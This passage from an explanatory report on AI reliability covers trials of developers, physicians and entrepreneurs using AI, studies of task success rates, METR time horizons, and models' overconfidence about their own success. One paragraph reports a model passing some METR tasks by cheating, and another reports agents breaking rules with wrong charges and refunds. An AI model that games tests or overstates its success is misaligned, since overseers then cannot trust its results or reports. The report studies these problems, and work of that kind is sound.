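Here T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the unexplained variation. The percentage change due to AI is e^β − 1, so a 19% slowdown corresponds to a β of about 0.17. Without the adjustment for F, the average times differ by 34%, because the coin flips happened to put slightly harder tasks on the AI side. The researchers also found a slowdown when they measured time from screen recordings instead of the developers' own reports.

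A single developer could easily have failed to notice the AI's effect, because each completed about 15 tasks of very different lengths and could not see how long a task would have taken under the other condition. But chance alone would have made some developers too optimistic and others too pessimistic, and their errors would roughly have cancelled out. The developers misjudged the AI's effect even though they were fairly good at forecasting how long tasks would take. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without.

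Some developers said working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. They might reasonably have continued because the work was easier, even though it was slower, but that would not explain why they thought they were faster.

These developers don't seem to have accepted many wrong answers. They kept fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, 75% said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% often had to make major changes to it. In the recordings the researchers analysed, when developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. The finished code did not look worse when they had used AI. The trial shows that careful people can catch a model's errors and still misjudge whether it saves them time.

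A coin flip determined which tasks developers could use AI on, so the trial doesn't directly show that they chose the wrong tasks to delegate. AI was optional on the tasks that allowed it, and developers went without it in only 16% of the analysed recordings of those tasks. Becker and colleagues suggest that optimism led developers to overuse AI, which is plausible, but they did not test whether a different choice of tasks would have saved time.

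The developers may have been roughly right about where AI helped most, though they were wrong about whether it helped overall. They said that it helped more with unfamiliar work, and one who had never used a tool called Git hooks thought AI had saved him three hours. The measured slowdowns were also larger on tasks where developers rated themselves as experienced, but the researchers warn that these subgroups are too small for firm conclusions.

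The slowdown applies to experts working on large projects they know well. Becker and colleagues don't claim that AI slows down most programmers, and earlier experiments had found that it sped them up. Some studies counted lines of code or completed changes, which can increase without developers doing more useful work. But in one experiment, developers using AI built a simple web server 56% faster. The developers' forecast of a 24% time saving would therefore have been reasonable for many other kinds of programming.

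### Newer tools and missing tasks

In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new recruits (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's time.

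The larger problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and the drop in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably discouraged others. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

Leaving out a few tasks that AI speeds up greatly can hide most of its benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. All ten would take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47%. If he withholds the tenth task, the experiment will show no saving.

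Other developers abandoned tasks that they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of his. Time also became harder to measure, because developers worked on something else while an agent ran. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026 and that its estimates of the speedup are likely too low, but it calls the data "only very weak evidence" of the speedup's size.

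The missing tasks distort the result most if developers correctly predicted which tasks AI would speed up, because they then withheld the tasks with the biggest gains. If their expectations were as unreliable as in the first trial, the missing tasks may not have been very different from the rest. Nobody timed the withheld tasks, so the new experiment can't show which is true.

The 19% slowdown is therefore out of date as an estimate for current tools, but nobody has shown that developers have become better at judging their own gain. VibeCodeHQ, a blog on AI programming, shows a METR chart of technical workers' own estimates that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable in early 2026. Value differs from time saved, and the workers may be right, but the first trial is a reason not to accept such reports without a measurement.

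### Doctors who received wrong advice

Accepting a wrong answer is easier to study because researchers can plant the errors themselves. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues did this in a 2025 trial with physicians. NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors, reports that the 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to receive either error-free advice or advice with serious mistakes inserted in three of the six cases. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the graders did not know which group a physician was in.

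Physicians given sound advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about 7 to 21. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. Yet only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

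The course clearly did not make the physicians immune to bad advice. It may have given them some protection, but the study had no untrained group to compare them with. The study also had no group working without AI, so the 14 points combine two effects. Some physicians may have lost the benefit of good advice and fallen back on their own judgement, while the bad advice led others away from a diagnosis they would have reached alone. The BCG experiment, which included people without AI, showed that the second effect can happen.

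Experience seems to give partial protection. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from a new AI product but that the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
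|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Over the last 40 mammograms, the suggestions were right 70% of the time. At the rates in the table, the least experienced radiologists would classify about 62% of those mammograms correctly, and the most experienced about 71%, barely better than the suggestions alone. The least experienced would have done better by accepting every suggestion, because they followed most of the wrong ones and rejected some of the right ones. Most real tools would not jump to a 30% error rate right after ten correct answers, so losses of this size may not carry over to ordinary practice.

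The same pattern appears among clinicians using a tool that helps diagnose autism. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40% of the time when it didn't. They also tended to feel more confident with the tool on, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and their confidence did not depend on whether the tool was right. This is some evidence that clinicians misjudge how much the tool helps them, as well as accepting its wrong answers.

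Doctors can also do worse by ignoring good advice. The review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed up to six cases each. Those who could use a language model scored 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it, so the physicians who could use it missed most of the possible benefit.

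In a later trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, access helped much more. All 60 physicians had been trained in AI. Those with a language model scored about 71%, against about 43% for those with only conventional resources. Training may explain why these physicians made better use of the model, but the trial doesn't test this because both groups had it, and the doctors in the two trials may have differed in other ways.

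If training does make doctors more willing to use AI advice, it could help them on cases where the model is right and hurt them where it is wrong. Telling doctors to be more suspicious would have the opposite effect. Neither improves results on both kinds of case unless doctors can tell the two apart, and an overall reliability rating doesn't help them do that.

### Business owners in Kenya

A medical case has a correct diagnosis, but advice about running a shop can be sensible for one owner and harmful for another. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, studied this in a five-month field experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. They randomly gave some of them access to a business assistant running on GPT-4 and measured the businesses' revenues and profits.

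On average, the assistant had no detectable effect. But *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, published in *Management Science*, reports that entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing poorly did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. If half the owners lost 10% and the other half gained 15%, the average would be a gain of 2.5%, which is hard to detect when small businesses' income varies so much.

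The evidence that the groups differ is stronger than the evidence for either group's figure. An earlier version by Otis and colleagues put the loss at about 8%, so the estimate has changed slightly but is still a loss. The gain for strong performers is also tentative, as the article's "may have" suggests.

The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, so the difference seems to come from which advice they acted on. In an invented example, the assistant tells two shopkeepers to cut prices, advertise more and stock a new product. One knows her customers come for convenience, so she keeps her prices the same, while the other cuts them and earns less on every sale.

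The weaker entrepreneurs' mistake is therefore closest to accepting a wrong answer, though the same advice could be right for someone else. ICTworks, a blog about technology in development work, instead attributes the result to weaker entrepreneurs asking for help with harder problems, which the assistant couldn't handle well. That would mean they chose the wrong tasks to delegate, but the published article reports no sign that differences in the questions explain the gap.

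The weaker consultants at BCG appeared to gain the most from GPT-4, at least on the shoe assignment. A likely reason for the contrast with the Kenyan entrepreneurs is that these consultants could get a high grade by copying a good answer. An entrepreneur has to decide which suggestions suit her business and then carry them out, and an owner who is already struggling may be worse at both. This is a guess, because the two studies differ in many other ways. But a rating of the assistant's advice would have been about the same for both groups of entrepreneurs and would not have predicted that one would lose money.

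### Choosing what to delegate

None of these trials shows people doing worse because they gave AI the wrong tasks. In the medical trials, for example, the researchers chose the cases. The clearest evidence of poor delegation is still Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment with mathematics problems, though most participants found the best policy with practice.

Practice with AI may help less at work. In the first METR trial, developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. The one developer with more than 50 hours seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. But after publication, a second developer corrected his records and said he had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. AI had slowed him down, and adding his tasks to the group with more than 50 hours reduced its speedup to about zero. Two developers are too few to show whether long experience helps.

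Companies can learn in more ways than individuals because they can compare results across many staff and change who does what. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) describes interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. It is a vendor's account of its own customers, and as TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs* points out, it leaves out companies that tried Claude and gave it up. Those companies are the most likely to have found that AI did not suit their work.

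The interviews covered about 300 uses of AI. According to Inc. Russia, companies reported more or better work in 55% of them and no clear benefit in 19%. That 19% includes 5% where checking the output used up the time saved, 6% where another step in the process held things up, and 8% where the effect was uncertain. People mentioned the amount of AI output they had to review 49 times, more than any other problem, and regulation four times.

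These figures come mostly from interviews, not financial results. The developers in METR's first trial would have told an interviewer that AI saved them a fifth of their time, so the true share of uses where checking cancels the saving could be well above 5%. It could also be lower if some staff overstate their checking time because they fear for their jobs.

The companies that reported the most benefit had reorganised work around AI, often by moving people to tasks it couldn't yet do, such as dealing with customers. This requires a company to know AI's limits, which keep changing. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) reports that much of the AI software these companies had bought from outside suppliers was outdated within months because newer models had surpassed it. A division of work based on last year's limits would keep people on tasks that AI can now do.

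One company hoped AI would let it avoid 90% of the hiring it had planned for claims processing. Once the process was automated, two minutes was supposed to be enough to check a claim, but staff kept spending more than ten minutes on some. Inc. Russia attributes this to resistance from workers who fear losing their jobs. The staff may also have found errors that a two-minute check would miss. The company could find out by doing both the short and long checks on a sample of claims and counting the errors that only the long one catches.

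## Whether better models make a single rating good enough

GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.5 in early 2025 failed at work that their successors may do well. If newer models are getting better at almost everything, their competence may still be uneven but too slightly to matter, and a designer could go back to a single reliability rating. The best evidence for this view comes from a large study of ordinary work.

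### A rising tide

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two ways AI could improve. In a crashing wave, models quickly go from almost always failing to almost always succeeding on a narrow band of tasks. In a rising tide, they get somewhat better at everything. To find out which is happening, the MIT researchers tested 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 on 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations.

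GPT-5 wrote short, self-contained examples of each task, and five models answered each example in up to 700 words. A worker with at least six months' experience in the occupation then scored the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 meant a manager would accept the answer without edits, 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and 9 meant it was better. Of the 60,845 scores, 60% were at least 7, 49.7% were at least 8, and 27% were 9.

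The results look like a rising tide: newer models improved about equally on short and long tasks, and success rates rose by similar amounts in most of the 22 job families. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate, counting scores of 7 or more, rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Average success ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, a narrower range than the word "jagged" suggests.

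Mertens and colleagues project that, if the trend continues, success rates on most of these tasks will reach 88% to 97% by 2030. IBM Think reports a projection of 80% to 95% by 2029, based on an earlier version of the study with about 17,000 evaluations. The researchers regard their projection as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

In their equation, the odds of success rise by about half each year for tasks of every length. It puts the best models' success rate in mid-2024 at 67% on six-minute tasks and 44% on five-day tasks. For the start of 2030, it predicts about 95% and 89%, which would shrink the gap from 23 points to about 7. Competence would then be more even for anyone who needs success above a fixed level. But long tasks would go from failing 1.7 times as often as short ones to failing 2.4 times as often. Gans's model similarly predicts that scale reduces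 errors without removing relative unevenness.

Some features of the study may make models look more even than they are. The study first used GPT-4 to remove tasks on which a language model seemed unlikely to save at least 10% of a worker's time, and used GPT-5 to remove examples that needed outside information. These filters exclude much of the work that involves opening files or going back and forth with colleagues. The scores also record whether a worker thought an answer was acceptable, not whether it was correct. At BCG, graders gave high marks for coherence to notes that recommended the wrong brand. Finally, each job family's figure averages many different tasks, which can hide large differences between them.

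### Benchmarks that move together

Scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto, 2024) found that a single underlying factor accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' scores on a set of standard benchmarks. Organisations can therefore sensibly combine many tests into one index of capability. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares four broad measures of progress, including such an index, and reports that several began rising faster around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. It warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks where correct answers are harder to verify.

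Karpathy's contrast between correlated human skills and uneven AI skills needs qualifying, because a model that beats its rivals on one test usually beats them on others. But this is a correlation across models, so it mainly helps in choosing between them. Suppose three models get 60%, 70% and 80% of contract questions right, and 40%, 50% and 60% of tax questions. The scores are perfectly correlated, so a buyer who has seen only the contract scores can pick the best model for tax. That model still gets 40% of tax questions wrong, and the correlation doesn't help the buyer tell which ones.

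Statisticians often describe a common factor with an equation for the chance p that model m gets case i right:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of m − difficulty of i

Increasing a model's ability by 1 raises its chance of success from 50% to 73% on one case and from 10% to 23% on another. Every case improves, but users still have to know which cases are hard for models, and those may not be the ones people find hard. The equation also implies that a more able model is never less likely to get a case right. This seems too simple, because researchers have found negative flips after updates, where the new model fails cases the old one got right, and in paraphrase tests models with similar averages succeed on different questions. A common factor is a good reason to expect the next model to be better overall, but a much weaker reason to trust a particular answer.

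### Task length as a guide to failure

In the MIT data, giving a model only short tasks would do very little to solve this problem. Across all 41 models, the fitted success rate was 68% on tasks that take a person ten minutes, 62% on 100-minute tasks and 55% on 1,000-minute tasks. Task length barely helped predict whether an answer would be acceptable, with a pseudo-R² of 0.005, where 0 means no help and 1 means perfect prediction. In 11 of the 22 job families, the researchers found no statistically significant relationship between length and success.

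This partly supports a single rating, because roughly the same average applies to short and long tasks. But a 60% average is a poor guide to any one task, and length doesn't help a user predict which tasks the models will fail. A designer also can't reach high reliability by limiting task length, since even the best models were predicted to succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about five minutes.

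Some of the unexplained variation must come from the workers, because only one person scored each answer and another might have disagreed. Another feature of a task might predict failure much better than length does.

### Reliability and accuracy in agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) examines more directly whether reliability improves along with accuracy. The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the study used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

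Each agent did every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail 20% of the time, and asked the agents how confident they were in their results. They grouped the measurements into four dimensions borrowed from safety engineering.

| Dimension | What it covers | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same result, similar steps and similar cost on repeated runs | Little improvement, and larger models are often less consistent |
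| Robustness | Accuracy despite tool faults, new formats and reworded instructions | Most models already cope with faults and formats; modest gains on rewording |
| Predictability | Confidence that matches the success rate and is higher for successes than failures | Better match; better separation of successes from failures on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are | Fewer violations, though wrong charges and refunds remain the most common |

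Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but a combined score for the first three dimensions rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistent behaviour is easier on τ-bench's airline tasks because they offer a limited set of actions, while an agent browsing the web can go wrong in more ways.

The results on confidence matter most to someone deciding when to check an agent's work. Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual success, improved noticeably in recent models. But an agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though its reports don't show which tasks it failed. On τ-bench, most models' confidence identified their failures no better than chance. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

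The consistency results need more careful interpretation, because an agent's consistency can fall even when it does at least as well on every task. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds or fails on all five of its attempts scores 1, while one that succeeds on three of five scores 0.04. Suppose an old agent always solves four tasks out of ten and always fails the other six, so its accuracy is 40% and its consistency is 1. A new agent always solves the same four and solves each of the other six on three attempts out of five. Its accuracy is higher, at 76%, but its consistency is only 0.42.

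Low consistency can therefore be a temporary stage as agents become competent. It still makes a single rating less useful, because a user can learn which six tasks the old agent fails but can't tell in advance which attempts the new agent will get wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues also respond to the objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They agree that a model that is always right would be reliable, but argue that current models are far from that on realistic tasks. Their evidence is limited to two benchmarks, with one kind of agent software on each, and a language model judged the safety violations. Within those limits, the evidence counts against assuming that reliability will improve as fast as accuracy.

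### One model, several time horizons

In its widely cited chart of AI progress, METR rates each model by the length of task it can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert and fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve gives an 80% chance.

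The choice between them makes a large difference. The figures below come from METR's original set of tasks, and a forum user, tdko, reported the ones for GPT-5.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |

Opus 4.5 looks more than twice as capable as GPT-5 when the required success rate is 50%, but about equally capable when it is 80%. The estimate of its 50% horizon, the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

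How far the two horizons differ depends on how steeply success falls with length. If the log-odds of success fall by s for each tenfold increase in length, then

50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon = 10^(1.386/s)

where 1.386 is the log-odds of an 80% success rate. Mertens and colleagues estimate s at 1.08 for METR's data, which makes the 50% horizon about 19 times the 80% horizon. For their own workplace tasks, s is 0.27 and the ratio is over 100,000. A time horizon for that kind of work says almost nothing until someone fixes the required success rate, and Mertens and colleagues prefer to track success rates instead.

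Ratings also changed when METR switched to a new set of tasks and new testing software in January 2026. METR (2026) reports that its horizon estimates rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Opus 4.5, but fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4. The models had not changed, yet Opus 4.5's estimated horizon went from about 2.1 times GPT-5's to 1.5 times. The small number of long tasks may partly explain such shifts. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 in the relevant range, so one or two more successes can noticeably raise a model's horizon.

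A model's rating also depends on the scoring rules. In June 2026, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol three different horizons, depending on how it treated attempts in which the model cheated. Suppose a model solves four of ten tasks honestly, passes three by cheating and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the researchers drop those three attempts, and 70% if they count them as successes. A company that wants working software would probably choose the first, but someone studying what the model could do might have reason to report all three.

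METR's time horizon chart is better evidence of how fast models are improving than of what any one model can do. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

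Even the measured pace of AI improvement depends on how well the time a task takes humans reflects its difficulty for AI. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which used 228 tasks and 26 models, found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

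METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. Models designed evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had a similar weakness.

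Results from real workplaces may also lag behind METR's chart. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of task AI completes with 80% success inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of the chart predict. This could be because benchmarks overstate progress on messy work, or because staff give better models harder tasks of the same length.

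### When one rating is enough

A single rating is enough when the machine's lowest local reliability meets the level the stakes require. For the event organiser with the guest list, that level was 95%. Someone asking for team name ideas might lose a tenth as much from a bad suggestion as she gains from a good one, so by the same calculation she needs only 9%. A current model probably exceeds that even where it is weakest, so she doesn't need to know its weak areas.

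How reliable a model must be also depends on the level of automation. A mistake usually does less harm when a person reviews the answer before it takes effect, provided she can recognise the mistake. Rabanser and colleagues similarly write that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but unacceptable working alone.

A single rating can be enough for some organisations. For example, a firm that processes thousands of small claims and cares only about its total losses can decide whether to use a model based on the model's average reliability, weighted by the firm's own mix of claims. It would lose the benefit of sending hard claims to people, but the decision would be sound as long as the mix and the model stayed the same.

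Better models do make an average more informative about the worst cases. If a machine has an overall rating of R, and one kind of case makes up a share w of the work, the machine's reliability on that kind is at least

1 − (1 − R)/w

because errors on those cases can't exceed the total number of errors. The table shows the lowest reliability that each rating allows.

| Overall rating | A kind that makes up 10% of the work | A kind that makes up 1% |
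|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0% | 0% |
| 97% | 70% | 0% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 50% |
| 99.95% | 99.5% | 95% |

The success rates that Mertens and colleagues project for 2030 fall in the first two rows. At 97%, a designer could rule out very poor performance on common kinds of case, but the machine might still fail every time on a kind that comes up once in 100 cases. Guaranteeing the organiser's 95% on cases that rare would require an overall rating of 99.95%. These are worst cases, and a real machine may well do better, but a designer who has only the average can't assume that it will.

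Showing that a machine is highly reliable also takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that its reliability on one kind of case is above 95%, a tester needs 59 correct answers in a row on randomly chosen cases. To show reliability above 99.9% with the same confidence, she needs almost 3,000. A perfect score on τ-bench's 26 tasks would still be compatible with failure on about 11% of similar tasks. In aviation, according to Rabanser and colleagues, the American regulator's target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Test flights alone could not demonstrate that, so engineers also calculate how failures of individual parts could combine. Developers have no comparable way to calculate how often a language model will give a wrong answer.

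Neither Mertens nor Rabanser identifies a function whose worst cases reach 95%, though neither set out to find one. GPT-6 Astra's average score on ARC-AGI-3 was near perfect, but it depended on the harness, so a rating based on it would apply only to that setup. A much narrower function, such as adding two numbers with a calculator program, would probably reach 95% even in its worst cases. Its inputs are easy to list and its answers are easy to check, as with the conventional automation for which engineers developed reliability ratings.

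## What could replace a fixed rating

Few uses of a language model are as narrow as those of a calculator program, for which a single rating may be enough. The main alternatives are to rate narrower categories of cases separately, to use the system's own confidence, to approve a specific version for stated conditions, and to decide how much authority the system gets by how easily people can catch and undo its mistakes.

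### Rating smaller kinds of case

With separate ratings, a designer could let the air traffic software recommend solutions when aircraft are in level flight and leave the controller to compare options when one is climbing.

The main difficulty is the amount of testing, because each kind of case needs its own run of about 3,000 correct answers to show a failure rate below 0.1%. This number comes from the statistical rule of three. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n is roughly 3/p. Testing 50 kinds of case therefore takes 150,000 answers. If an expert takes five minutes to mark each answer, that is 12,500 hours, or about seven years of full-time work, and the testing has to start again whenever the model is updated.

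Even with 150,000 trials, a machine just over the limit on all 50 kinds would pass on two or three of them by luck. Keeping the chance of any false pass to 5% takes about 6,900 trials for each kind, or 345,000 in total. A good machine can also fail the test. If its true failure rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error.

Looser targets need far fewer trials. With a 5% limit on the failure rate, all 50 kinds of case together need only about 3,000. Separate ratings are therefore practical where mistakes do little harm or a person will catch them, but rarely where a machine would act alone on something serious. A tester could save trials by assuming that similar kinds of case have similar failure rates, but jagged capability is a reason to doubt that.

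She could also retest only what has changed. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends this whenever a prompt, tool or model changes. It works well when a company edits the instructions for one task, but it saves little testing when the developer retrains the model, because any kind of case may then have new errors.

Separate ratings also require a designer to know where to divide the cases. Someone testing GPT-4 in 2023 might have separated marketing from finance, but few people would have made a category for the trap in the Kleding case before seeing GPT-4 miss it. No sensible list of tasks would separate "at most 600 words" from "at most 610" either.

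Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives a more general reason for doubt. She objects to using hardware methods for AI, including the fault-tree analysis that the 2000 model recommended, because software fails through design faults and not at random. She also rejects failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and the effects of each failure.

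Pan and colleagues still find that second method useful if engineers extend it to the connections between parts. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, though no single part has obviously failed. An engineer who thinks of outdated documents can add them to the list and test for them, but neither approach helps much with a failure nobody has imagined.

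Some of those failures will appear only in use, so companies should keep records of them. But as Pan and colleagues point out, incident records can't give a failure rate unless someone also counts how often people used the system. Ten bad answers about contracts would be much more alarming in 50 uses than in 50,000.

### Using the system's own confidence

If a system could tell which of its answers were likely to be wrong, nobody would have to list the kinds of case in advance. In selective prediction, the system answers when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise leaves the case to a person. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines coverage as the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk as the average loss on those answers, which is the error rate if every error counts the same. A higher threshold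 can reduce errors, but it leaves more cases to people.

Suppose the event organiser's chatbot counts 1,000 guest lists and gets 900 right. As before, a correct count saves her $1 and a wrong one costs her $19.

| Counts she accepts | Right | Wrong | Selective risk | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 10% | −$1,000 |
| The 700 with the highest confidence | 680 | 20 | 2.9% | +$300 |
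| The 400 with the highest confidence | 396 | 4 | 1% | +$320 |
| The 200 with the highest confidence | 199 | 1 | 0.5% | +$180 |

Of these options, accepting 400 is best, even though accepting 200 produces fewer errors. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scores systems in a similar way, so that answering raises a system's score only if the share of its answers that are correct exceeds the user's break-even point, here 95%.

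The gain depends entirely on whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If it didn't, any 400 counts would include about 40 errors, and she would lose $400. Researchers often measure this separation with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence is useless for sorting, and 1 means it sorts perfectly. Calibration is separate, because a model can overstate its confidence in every answer and still rank the answers correctly.

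How much a threshold helps varies between tasks. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares confidence scores based on word probabilities with scores from having the model check its own answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI-3, self-checking let Qwen-7B answer 46.3% of questions with errors held to 10%, up from 0.9%. On TruthfulQA, with the model answering 80% of questions, self-checking reduced errors only from 44.4% to 39.5%, while a different word-probability score reduced them to 37.5%. A designer would therefore still need to know the kinds of task in order to choose a confidence score for each.

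### How well models predict their own success

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on models' predictions of their own success. In one, models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. All overestimated their success, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. Only the Claude models' estimates tended to improve as general capability rose.

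In another experiment, each model was offered nine work contracts in turn. It earned $1 if it accepted and solved the task, and lost $1 if it accepted and failed. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve about half. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the ones it could solve would earn about 50 cents per contract offered. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 reduced its acceptance rate to about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its acceptance rate and earned about nothing.

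Sonnet 3.5 had become more cautious without getting better at telling the tasks apart. The caution helped because its estimates already contained some information. Declining contracts at random would still have earned nothing on average.

In the last experiment, models attempted 499 software repairs and re-estimated their chance of success after every action. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and more slowly on tasks they would fail, so their AUROC, which measures how well the estimates separate successes from failures, improved at first and later fell below its starting point. Most OpenAI models became somewhat better at separating the two, but only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.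 Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

The researchers had to switch off hidden reasoning in the first two experiments, because a model could otherwise solve the task before predicting whether it would succeed. They also didn't compare the models with people, so the results don't show that programmers would make better predictions.

Newer models were just as overconfident on harder work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult software tasks. A separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after reading the finished code.

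| Model | Average estimate after the work | Actual success | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished code did not help the agents tell successes from failures and may have made them slightly worse at it, though none of the differences between the last two columns is statistically significant. In one case, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success because the repair depended on an exact name that it might not find. After reading a plausible repair, an agent on the same model estimated 82%, but the repair failed. Good presentation seems to have hidden the problem, as it did in the Kleding notes.

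Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence usually fell for GPT and Claude during the work, whereas Barkan and colleagues saw it rise for the Claude Sonnet models. The change was little help in either study. In the first, confidence fell about as much on tasks the models would solve as on those they would fail.

Overconfidence alone is fairly easy to correct. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard statistical adjustment brought the confidence estimates close to actual success rates. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that agents' stated confidence can help rank cases but needs such an adjustment before anyone treats it as a probability.

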